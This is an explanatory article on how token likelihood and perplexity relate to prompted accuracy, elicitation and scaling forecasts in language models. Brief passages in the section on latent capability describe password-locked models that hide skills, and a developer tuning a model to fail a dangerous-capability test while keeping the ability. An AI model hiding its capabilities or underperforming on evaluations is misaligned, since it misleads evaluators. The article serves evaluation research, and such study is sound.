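# Whether token-level likelihood predicts what prompted language models can do

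## Token probabilities, prompted answers and latent capability

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next token (usually a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Researchers can use these estimates to measure what a model has learned by taking a true sentence, or the correct answer to a test question, and reading off the probability the model assigns to it. More commonly, they put the question to the model in a prompt and mark its reply. The two measurements often disagree. A model may assign the right answer a high probability and still reply with something else, or reply correctly when the answer's probability looked unremarkable. How well the probability predicts the reply matters to people who want to compare models during training with little compute, and to people who have to judge whether a model could do something dangerous that it does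 not do when asked.

### From tokens to perplexity

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The software can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

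To measure text, nobody picks anything. The evaluator supplies the whole passage, and a single pass through the model yields the probability of every token in it given the tokens before. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the standard formulas, which also run inside the open-source evaluation software that they maintain. Take the sentence "Iron is a metal." and suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns these probabilities to its five tokens:

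| Token | Probability, given what precedes it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1/1024 | −6.93 |
| is | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| a | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| metal | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| . | 1/2 | −0.69 |

The log-likelihood of the sentence, −13.86, is the sum of the last column and the logarithm of the whole sentence's probability, which is about one in a million. Each additional token lowers the sum or, at best, leaves it unchanged, so long texts score worse than short ones whatever they contain. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Here the average is 13.86 divided by 5, or 2.77, and its exponential is 16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

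Perplexity still depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second model treats "metal." as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, with everything else unchanged. The sentence is as probable as before, but its total log probability is now averaged over four tokens, so the perplexity is 32. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability by the text's length in bytes. For this sentence, that is 20 bits divided by 16 bytes, or 1.25 for both models.

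Half of those 20 bits come from the opening word, because nothing before it indicates that the sentence will be about iron. Those 10 bits don't measure whether the model has learned that iron is a metal. The perplexity of a whole sentence always depends on how well the model predicts words like this one, as well as the fact of interest.

### Ways of scoring one question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, uses as an example a school science question on whether Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. The gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct, is iron. An evaluator can measure a model's knowledge of this answer in at least five ways.

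| Method | What the model receives | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Statement ranking | Four separate sentences, such as "Earth's core consists mainly of iron" | The perplexity of each sentence; the lowest wins |
| Option scoring, options hidden | The question, then "Answer:" | The likelihood of each option's text |
| Option scoring, options shown | The question, the lettered options, then "Answer:" | The likelihood of each letter (or of each option's text) |
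| Gold-solution likelihood | The question | The likelihood of a full written solution that ends in "iron" |
| Prompted accuracy | The question, usually with an instruction | The text that the model generates, marked right or wrong |

Statement ranking requires the least of a model, since it involves no question, instruction or choice among options. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each option of a multiple-choice question as a declarative sentence, keeping as much of the original wording as possible, and then compared the perplexities. The method works only if the true sentence is more probable than the false ones. A sentence saying that Earth's core is made of iron must beat one that says magma, even if "magma" often appears near "Earth's core" in texts. The model may also assign probability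 to a different phrasing of the right answer, such as "iron and nickel" or "mostly iron", but the evaluator counts only the phrasing on the list.

Scoring the options after the question, without showing them, adds a small demand: the model has to treat what follows "Answer:" as a reply. For an answer a made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and a question q, the score is

log P(a | q) = Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),

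and the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Because the sum favours short options, evaluators often divide it by the number of tokens, characters or bytes. Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood of the same option after a bare "Answer:" with no question, which leaves the amount by which the question raised its probability. Gu and colleagues recommend this where the right option is an unusual phrase; their example is "Whirlpool bath", which any model finds less likely than "Bathtub" before it has seen a question. No correction rescues an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense unless the other options are in view.

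To answer by letter, the model must also connect "iron" with "B" and then produce "B", a skill that has nothing to do with geology. Gu and colleagues followed one base model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Early on, the likelihood of the answer texts already gave a useful signal, while scores by letter were at chance. The model began to pick up the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens, and from then on it scored higher by letter. Biderman and colleagues found the same split between finished models on the harder part of ARC, a science test on which guessing yields about 25%. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% by answer text and 26.6% by letter, while Mistral-7B scored 50.1% by answer text and 72.4% by letter. GPT-NeoX-20B had therefore learned more school science than its near-chance letter score suggests.

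*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) averages the probability that a model gives to a benchmark's gold solutions, given the problems. A gold solution is a complete worked answer of the kind supplied with mathematics problems, so the model has to favour one author's method and wording. If a solution is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, which is good prediction, the whole solution has a probability of about two in ten billion. The same model might still solve the problem most of the time in its own words. The raw probability is therefore not an estimate of accuracy, though comparing it across models can be informative.

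Prompted accuracy depends more than the other measures on abilities besides knowing the fact. The model must follow the instruction, settle on an answer and put it in a form that the marking rule recognises. Bondielli and colleagues asked for the letter alone, allowed 15 new tokens and counted a reply that named several options as an error. In early trials they noticed that a stray space after the prompt's final colon could make several base models fail, often by ending the text immediately. Other marking rules are far more lenient. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) put 500 trivia questions to each model, allowed up to 400 tokens per reply and accepted any reply that contained one of the listed answers, so "not iron but nickel" would pass even if the correct answer was iron.

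When the model samples its replies, evaluators can also give it several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the evaluator draws n replies to a problem and s of them are correct, the usual estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With two correct replies in ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

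### Latent capability and elicitation

Much of the disagreement between these methods depends on whether the model has had training beyond text prediction. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may well continue a question with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training data. A post-trained model is trained further to follow instructions or solve tasks, using example replies or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful outputs. Evaluators adapt the prompt accordingly. Bondielli and colleagues gave base models an unfinished sentence about the correct answer to complete, and asked instruction-trained models a direct question inside their chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Biderman and colleagues consider likelihood scoring useful for small, weak or base models, which may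 not be able to write a usable answer, and regard generated text as closer to how people use finished products.

A wrong reply can thus have more than one cause. Hu and Levy (2023) made this point about grammar in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A prompt that asks whether a sentence is good English tests both whether the model's probabilities reflect the grammatical rule and whether the model can report the result in words. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such prompts does not prove that the model lacks the rule.

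A latent capability is an ability that the model's weights support but that a given prompt does not bring out. The clearest cases are artificial, such as the models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which were trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password. Someone without the password would struggle to find a prompt that reveals these skills, but further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered them.

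Elicitation is any attempt to bring out an ability that a model already has. Methods include rewording the prompt, adding worked examples, giving the model access to tools, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of data. The elicitation gap is the accuracy under the strongest elicitation tried minus the accuracy under a stated reference prompt. If a model scores 40% with a plain reference prompt, 55% with examples added and 70% after fine-tuning, the gap is 30 percentage points. A poorly written reference prompt inflates the gap, while too little effort at elicitation can hide it. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a large gap does not by itself show that the model already had the ability.

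In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with a description of how testers elicited the capability. Their audit of published evaluations suggests that such descriptions are rare. Among full-text articles that tested reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

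### Three meanings of "predict"

The question whether likelihood predicts ability can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that likelihood predicts prompted performance can mean that likelihood ranks models correctly: of two models, the one with the better likelihood score also answers more questions correctly when prompted. The scored text need not resemble the test, and researchers often compare a model's perplexity on general web or encyclopedia text with its benchmark scores. A stronger version of the claim is that likelihood predicts the accuracy itself, not just the order. Schaeffer and colleagues try this using the likelihood of gold solutions, fitting a curve to models trained with less compute and using it to forecast pass@k for the model trained with the most.

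The claim that likelihood predicts performance can also mean that it picks out which questions a given model will get right. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests this on four models. The researchers placed the verified answer in a short natural reply, computed perplexity over the answer's tokens only, and grouped the questions by how well the model had recalled the answer when it generated its own reply. Perplexity tended to be lowest where recall was complete, higher where it was partial and highest where it failed. This is a tendency across groups of questions, and individual questions can go against it.

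Finally, the claim that likelihood predicts capability can mean that it predicts what a model could do with stronger elicitation, such as fine-tuning or a better prompt. To test this, researchers can take the items the model now gets wrong and check whether stronger elicitation mainly corrects those where the gold answer already had a fairly high likelihood, rather than those where it had a low one.

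Likelihood can predict accuracy across models without predicting it across questions or after fine-tuning. Larger models usually have lower perplexity and higher accuracy, so perplexity could rank twenty models of very different sizes almost perfectly. Within any one of those models, the likelihood of an answer might mostly reflect how common the word is, and be a poor guide to which questions the model gets right. Even a measure that separates a model's current right answers from its wrong ones could give all the wrong ones similar scores, and then it wouldn't help forecast the effect of fine-tuning.

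### Training runs and dangerous abilities

People who compare training runs mostly need likelihood to rank models, so a measure that understates every model's ability by the same amount still works for them. They have to choose between data mixtures or designs while the models are small or half trained, when, as Gu and colleagues note, generated answers and mathematics problems give little useful signal. Likelihood also takes little compute to measure, since scoring a known answer requires one pass through the model, while estimating pass@k for large k requires thousands of sampled solutions per problem.

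Deciding whether a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, because ranking models does not help and the error to avoid is underestimating the ability. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines for measuring what a model could do after some improvement as well as what it does as delivered. Thieves or insiders might fine-tune the model; the many users of a widely deployed model will try approaches that the testers did not; and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the specific test while keeping most of the underlying ability. In a companion report, METR (2024) describes adding a safety margin for abilities that later work could unlock. Developers have adopted some of this reasoning. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to using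 fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and tools to learn a model's "full capabilities", with effort scaled to the resources of the people who might misuse it.

Elicitation of that kind is laborious, and nobody can try every prompt. A likelihood measure that forecast its outcome would save work, but evaluators could use it to clear a model only if a low score meant that no realistic effort could bring the ability out. Outside evaluators face a further obstacle because many companies that sell access to their models do not release the token probabilities. Hu and Levy encountered this problem when OpenAI removed the option of obtaining the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its models, two days before a conference accepted their paper.

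## How an answer's likelihood is turned into accuracy

Evaluators who have a model's token probabilities still need a rule for turning them into right and wrong answers. On multiple-choice tests, the rule is usually a short series of calculations. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* to find out why likelihood improves predictably with more training compute, while accuracy on particular tests often does not.

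### From likelihood to right or wrong

The chain begins with the log-likelihood of the correct option c, given the question q. Its exponential is the option's probability, P(c | q). A model often gives much of its probability to text that is not on the list of options, so the evaluator next divides by the total for the listed options o₁, o₂ and so on:

share of c = P(c | q) / Σ P(oⱼ | q).

An item counts as right if the correct option has the largest share of the likelihood. The fraction of right items is accuracy by option scoring, not prompted accuracy, because the model writes nothing.

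Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smaller and a larger model face the same question with two options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.91 | −2.81 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Share of the correct option | 67% | 46% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option three times the probability that the smaller model does, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong option seven times the probability. This can happen when a model gets better at predicting the kind of answer that follows a question. A model that learns to predict a material after a question about Earth's core will give more probability to "magma" as well as to "iron".

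Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each family included models and saved intermediate versions trained with different amounts of compute. For every item, the researchers calculated how strongly the log-likelihood, and then each later quantity in the chain, correlated with compute across a family. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Taking the exponential left rank correlations unchanged because it preserves the order of the models. Dividing the result by the total for the listed options cut the proportion of items above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it again. Correlations weakened in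 this order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics, for all three correlation coefficients the researchers used.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal share, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It reflects small improvements that accuracy misses, but it correlated with compute no better than the correct option's share did, because both depend on the wrong options.

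An option with more than half of the total always wins, and one with less than an equal share (25% when there are four options) always loses, because at least one other option has more than an equal share. Between these thresholds, the result also depends on how the rest is divided. With four options, a correct option with 40% wins if each of the others has 20%, and loses if one of them has 50%.

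Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, so forecasting accuracy would require estimating the probability of each wrong option on each item. They found that correct and wrong options tend to gain probability together, which might make such estimates possible, but the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct one. Their correlations are for single items, though, and average accuracy over a thousand items can rise fairly steadily while many of the individual answers switch between right and wrong.

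Accuracy also misses any change in likelihood that leaves the same answer on top, which is a drawback when models are small and improve slowly. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on 26 models of 2 billion parameters, using 80 tasks in four languages. A score counted as useful if it rose during training, was clearly above chance and ranked models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. By that standard, the probability of the correct answer was more useful than accuracy for these models, though accuracy became competitive at 7 billion parameters or more. This doesn't show that the probability predicts what a model will reply. The choice of method still matters, because two setups, which differed in question format and averaging as well as in the score, ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders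 (a rank correlation of −0.6). A developer using one setup would have picked training data that looked among the worst under the other.

### How a lower loss can go with a lower accuracy

Developers usually average likelihood over many items and report the average negative log-likelihood, which they call the loss. Lower loss means better prediction. Take two models and four questions with two options each, where the probabilities of the two options add up to one:

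| | Probability of the correct answer on each item | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.425 | 50% |
| Model B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.511 | 100% |

Model A has the lower loss because it gives the correct answer a probability near 1 on two questions, and on the other two it gives the wrong option only slightly more probability than the correct one. Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, so the size of these margins doesn't affect it.

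A very low loss does guarantee high accuracy. When the model gets an item wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so the item adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total loss. If a fraction e of the items is wrong, the average loss is at least 0.693 × e, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by 0.693. A loss of 0.069 therefore guarantees an accuracy of about 90%. Model A's loss of 0.425 guarantees only 39%, and Model B's higher loss guarantees even less, although Model B gets every item right. The guarantee holds only for a loss computed on whole answers to the test questions, not for the loss on web pages or an average per token.

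### What greedy decoding guarantees

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it will produce any answer string that has a probability above one half given the prompt.

The proof takes a few lines. The probability of an answer made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ is a product:

P(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁).

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. None of these is greater than 1, so if the product is above one half, each of them must be too. Each token of the answer is then the most probable one at its position, so greedy decoding produces the whole answer.

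The guarantee holds only for the prompt the evaluator used to measure the probability. The string must also include the token that ends the reply; otherwise the model might write "iron" and continue with "and nickel". A large share of the probability among the listed options is not enough. If "iron" has a probability of 0.03 and "magma" 0.01, iron has 75% of their combined probability, but the model may well begin its reply with "The".

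Greedy decoding can also produce a string with a very low probability. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding will write it, though its total probability is only about one in 27,000. A low likelihood therefore does not show that the model would answer differently. The evaluation software that Biderman and colleagues maintain can check whether greedy decoding would produce an answer, though only in one exact wording. It does this in the same pass that computes the likelihood, by testing whether each token is the most probable at its position.

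The threshold of one half can't be lowered either. If "iron" has a probability of 0.49 and "The" has 0.51, greedy decoding begins with "The", even if that 0.51 is spread over so many replies that none of them comes close to 0.49. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives a less extreme example with four tokens. Greedy decoding finds a sequence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. It misses a more likely one, with 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054, because that sequence's second token has a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.4. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) points out that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

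### Competition between wordings

Low probabilities are common because most answers can be worded in many ways, and the wordings share the available probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In one of its examples, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. If the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because few people write "U.S. of A."

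Their remedy is a version of the correction that subtracts the option's log-likelihood after a neutral prompt:

score(o) = log P(o | q) − log P(o | d).

Here d is a short text that indicates the type of answer but not the question, such as "because" for a question about causes. The difference is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. By Bayes' rule, ranking options by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable they make the question, and several wordings of a correct answer can all make it probable. In an example about why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first more than fifty times as probable. When Holtzman and colleagues reversed the sentence and measured the log-likelihood of the bar closing given each time, it was about −12 for both.

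They compared scoring rules on 16 test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. PMI gave the best result, or tied for it, on between 62.5% and 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. Some of the exceptions were large. These are the accuracies of the biggest GPT-3 model on three tests:

| Test | Raw likelihood | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
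| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Each rule does best on one benchmark. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many of them sound odd even without the context. An ending's plausibility on its own is therefore useful evidence, but PMI subtracts it. On ARC Easy, the correct answers are often stock phrases, so favoring familiar wording helps.

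Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains from PMI to reduced competition between wordings. They tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, by reversing each item so that the model scored one fixed sentence after different openings, which removes that competition. PMI, average likelihood and raw likelihood then necessarily gave identical accuracies, because these rules can pick different answers only when the scored text differs. Comparing raw likelihood's accuracy on the reversed and original items is more informative. It was higher on the reversed items for four of the eight models, the same for one and lower for three, including the largest. The reversed sentences are somewhat less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit of removing competition. Still, the experiment is weak evidence that competition was the main cause.

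Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition from unlisted synonyms could change an answer. If the listed options have a total probability of M, unlisted synonyms can hold at most 1 − M. If the leading option is ahead of the runner-up by more than that, it would win even if the runner-up received the entire remainder. For example, if the two listed options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the lead is 0.20, so competition cannot change the answer. The same is true whenever one option has a probability above one half.

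They then tried to raise M in six models on three tests. Showing the options in the prompt raised it substantially. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers of instruction-trained models. Accuracy did not always rise with M. Across the prompts they tried on MMLU, the rank correlation between M and accuracy was about 1 for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, both trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for two models trained only to predict text. Listing the options made those two models more likely to produce one of the allowed strings but did not help them choose the right one. PMI improved accuracy when the options were hidden but generally lowered it for the strongest models. It can also introduce its own bias, because an answer that suits many questions has a high probability after the neutral prompt and so receives a lower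 score.

### Correcting for length

The most common correction for length divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data, uses this mean to measure a model's preference for an answer.

The per-token average can favor a wrong option because some of its tokens are easy to predict from earlier ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "iron" is one token with a probability of 0.20. The wrong option, "tectonic plates", has two tokens with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90, because "plates" is almost certain after "tectonic". The model is more than four times as likely to write "iron" (0.20 against 0.045), but the geometric mean for "tectonic plates" is 0.21, so the wrong option wins. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) rejects the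 per-token average for this reason, describing it as trading a bias toward short options for one toward predictable options. It uses PMI as its main score, a choice fixed in advance, and also calculates the raw sum and the average.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by length often works because it has a similar effect to PMI. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in an option is a rough guide to how improbable the option would be without the question.

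There is little good evidence that these corrections remove the effect of length. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that log-likelihood on HellaSwag still correlated with an answer's length after division by the number of bytes. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested length normalisation and PMI on models that answer questions about images. Both corrections improved accuracy where the correct option was shorter and reduced it where the correct option was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. Researchers often choose a correction by following a convention for each benchmark. For example, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of characters on ARC Easy and HellaSwag and uses PMI on ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA. A published accuracy from option scoring therefore depends partly on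 which correction was chosen for that benchmark.

### Reasoning before answering

When a model works through a problem before it answers, even a perfect correction for wording and length leaves out most of what matters. Let z stand for the reasoning that the model writes and y for its final answer. The probability that it ends up at y is

P(y | q) = Σ P(z | q) × P(y | q, z),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) explicitly distinguishes this sum from the probability of the same answer without any thinking, and the two can be far apart. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and gives "408" a probability of only 0.02 as an immediate reply. If it writes out its steps, they are sound 90% of the time, and after sound steps it answers 408 with a probability of 0.99. After faulty steps the probability is 0.01. The total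 is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01, or about 89%. An evaluator who scored "408" straight after the question would conclude that the model can hardly do the sum.

The same sum explains how a gold solution can have a tiny likelihood even when the model usually succeeds. If the model spreads a probability of 0.9 evenly over a million sound solutions, each one, including the gold solution, has a probability below one in a million.

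Nobody can add up all the terms because the number of possible reasoning texts is vast, as *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) notes. The simplest way to estimate the sum is to have the model write many solutions and count the correct ones. Scoring a single piece of reasoning is a poor substitute. For reasoning questions, *LUMOS* takes the geometric mean over the question, the model's own reasoning and the answer together. If the reasoning has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.90 each and the answer is one token, lowering the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.01 lowers the mean only from 0.90 to 0.88, leaving out the question's tokens.

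Accuracy under plain sampling is therefore the total probability of all the replies that the marking rule accepts, whatever their wording or reasoning. If the rule accepts the gold text, the likelihood of that text after the same prompt is one term in this total, so accuracy must be at least that high. A high likelihood shows that the model usually succeeds, but a low one is compatible with any accuracy from almost zero to almost 100%.

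Greedy decoding follows only one path, so it can fail where most samples succeed. If the most probable opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while five others have 0.12 each and lead to the right one, sampling is right 60% of the time and greedy decoding is always wrong. Even the most probable complete text can be unrepresentative. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) compares it to getting 100 heads in 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, which is the single most probable sequence. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) instead samples several pieces of reasoning and produces one answer supported across them. This method beat ordinary sampling, and when outputs were long it also beat a method that favours the most probable complete texts.

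### Several attempts

Small probabilities of success become important when a model can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k, the probability of at least one success, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01, the probability of 100 failures in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so pass@100 is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 attempts. A model that looks incapable after a handful of attempts may solve the problem fairly reliably within a few hundred, if the user can recognise the correct solution.

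Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which s were correct. Putting s/n into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises. With two successes in ten attempts, it gives 67% for pass@5. The usual estimate, which gives about 78%, is the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts out of the n that contain at least one success. This estimate is correct on average because each set is a fair trial of pass@k.

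If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is roughly k × p when p is small compared with 1/k, so its logarithm rises one-for-one with that of p. This is one reason to look for a law that links the log-likelihood of gold solutions to pass@k, as *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* does. Such a law must also account for differences between problems, because two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@100. On a benchmark of 100 problems, a model that solves every problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%, while a model that always solves one problem and never solves the rest scores 1% on both.

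## Whether loss predicts task performance across models

A low likelihood is compatible with almost any accuracy, but models with lower loss might still tend to be more accurate, because models that predict text well have usually learned more. Researchers test this by comparing loss with task results across many models, or across many checkpoints (versions of one model saved at different points in its training).

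In 2024, several groups proposed that a model's loss predicts its task performance. Gadre and colleagues used training compute to predict loss, then used loss to predict average accuracy. None of their 46 tasks required a model to generate its answer, so the forecasts did not cover prompted accuracy. Du and colleagues claimed that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold. Huang and colleagues reported that average benchmark scores rise as models compress text better. Compression is equivalent to loss here, because a program that encodes a text using a model's probabilities needs about as many bits as the text's negative base-2 log-likelihood.

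### From gold solutions to pass rates

In their 2025 work on generated answers, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to forecast how often a model solves mathematics problems. They used eight checkpoints of each of the eight Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, leaving out a few abnormal checkpoints. The models attempted 128 school word problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. The researchers sampled enough solutions to estimate pass@k for k up to 10,000.

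They then fitted three equations for the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is 0 when every problem gets solved and grows as the pass rate falls:

| Input | Equation for −log(pass@k) |
|---|---|
| Training compute C | E + A / C^α |
| Number of parameters N and of training tokens D | E + A / N^β + B / D^γ |
| Average probability G of the gold solutions | E + A × (−log G)^κ |

Each equation has its own constants, and they change with k. E is the part of the error that remains however large the model or however much data it sees. In the last equation, for a benchmark of n problems,

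G = (1/n) Σ P(gold solutionᵢ | problemᵢ).

The paper's text describes G as an average log-likelihood, but the formula averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. If three gold solutions have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰, their average is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from the most probable solution. If the model improved until the middle one had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, G would hardly change, whereas the average of the three natural logarithms would rise from −42.2 to −34.5. G therefore mostly reflects the few most probable solutions. Pass@1 is also an average of probabilities, so problems that the model almost never solves add little to it either.

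Schaeffer and colleagues tested the equations as forecasts by holding out the model with the most training compute, Pythia 12B trained on 300 billion tokens. They fitted each equation to checkpoints that used less compute, then measured the error in its prediction of the held-out model's pass rate. They repeated this with different limits on the checkpoints' compute. On GSM8K, the compute equation gave useful forecasts for k = 1 and k = 100 when the fit included a checkpoint with at least about a hundredth of the held-out model's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass@k). For k = 10,000, the fit needed a checkpoint with at least about a thirtieth of that compute, and the error stayed larger.

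The constants of the two equations without G kept changing until the fit included checkpoints within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The constants of the gold-solution equation settled sooner and were already close to their final values when the best checkpoint in the fit had used about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target.

Stable constants did not lead to better forecasts, though. All three equations predicted the large model's performance about equally well, with the gold-solution equation slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. Similarly, the equation with parameters and tokens fit the full set of checkpoints more closely than the compute equation did, but its errors were comparatively large for the checkpoints trained with the most compute.

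The gold-solution equation calculates a model's pass rate from that model's own likelihood. For an untrained model, a developer would have to forecast the likelihood first, and any error in that forecast would carry over to the pass rate. Likelihood and pass rate are related in much the same way in tiny Pythia models as in large ones, across five orders of magnitude of compute, but this does not show that a developer could forecast a large model's pass rate using a hundred-thousandth of its compute.

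The exponent κ was less stable on MATH. It settled only within about two orders of magnitude of the target, while the exponent of the compute equation was stable over three. Schaeffer and colleagues do not know whether the difference comes from the harder problems, the distance between the problems and the training data, or something else.

All of this evidence comes from one model family, which the researchers chose because it offers enough checkpoints with known training budgets. The fitted constants may reflect that family as much as the benchmark. For pass@1 on GSM8K, the compute equation has an E of about 2, which implies a ceiling of about 14% (e^−2) however much compute goes into training. Many later models, trained on other data, score far above that.

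It is also unclear, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, why the likelihood of one solution is so informative when many others are valid. A possible explanation is that better Pythia models give more probability to sound solutions of every style, in roughly constant proportions, so the likelihood of any one solution indicates the likelihood of the rest. The relation would then fail for a model that was trained to write solutions in a very different style or that had memorised the gold solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open how informative the likelihood would remain if developers optimised for it.

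### Equal loss on the same training data

Two models with the same loss on general text can get different results on a mathematics test, because their training data may have made one better at predicting news and the other better at predicting mathematics. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on others and on downstream tasks, and found that the pretraining data determined the trend. Changing the model size, optimisation settings or tokenizer generally had little effect, as did replacing a transformer, the usual design for language models, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently.

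These relations connect one loss to another. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state a broader principle, the "perplexity-capability correspondence", which holds that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. If it holds, it justifies their method of comparing designs by their loss in very small models, with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They assume the correspondence, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues, so their paper adds little independent evidence that equal loss means equal accuracy. They limit their approach to research that improves the model while keeping the data fixed, and expect research on the data itself to need other techniques.

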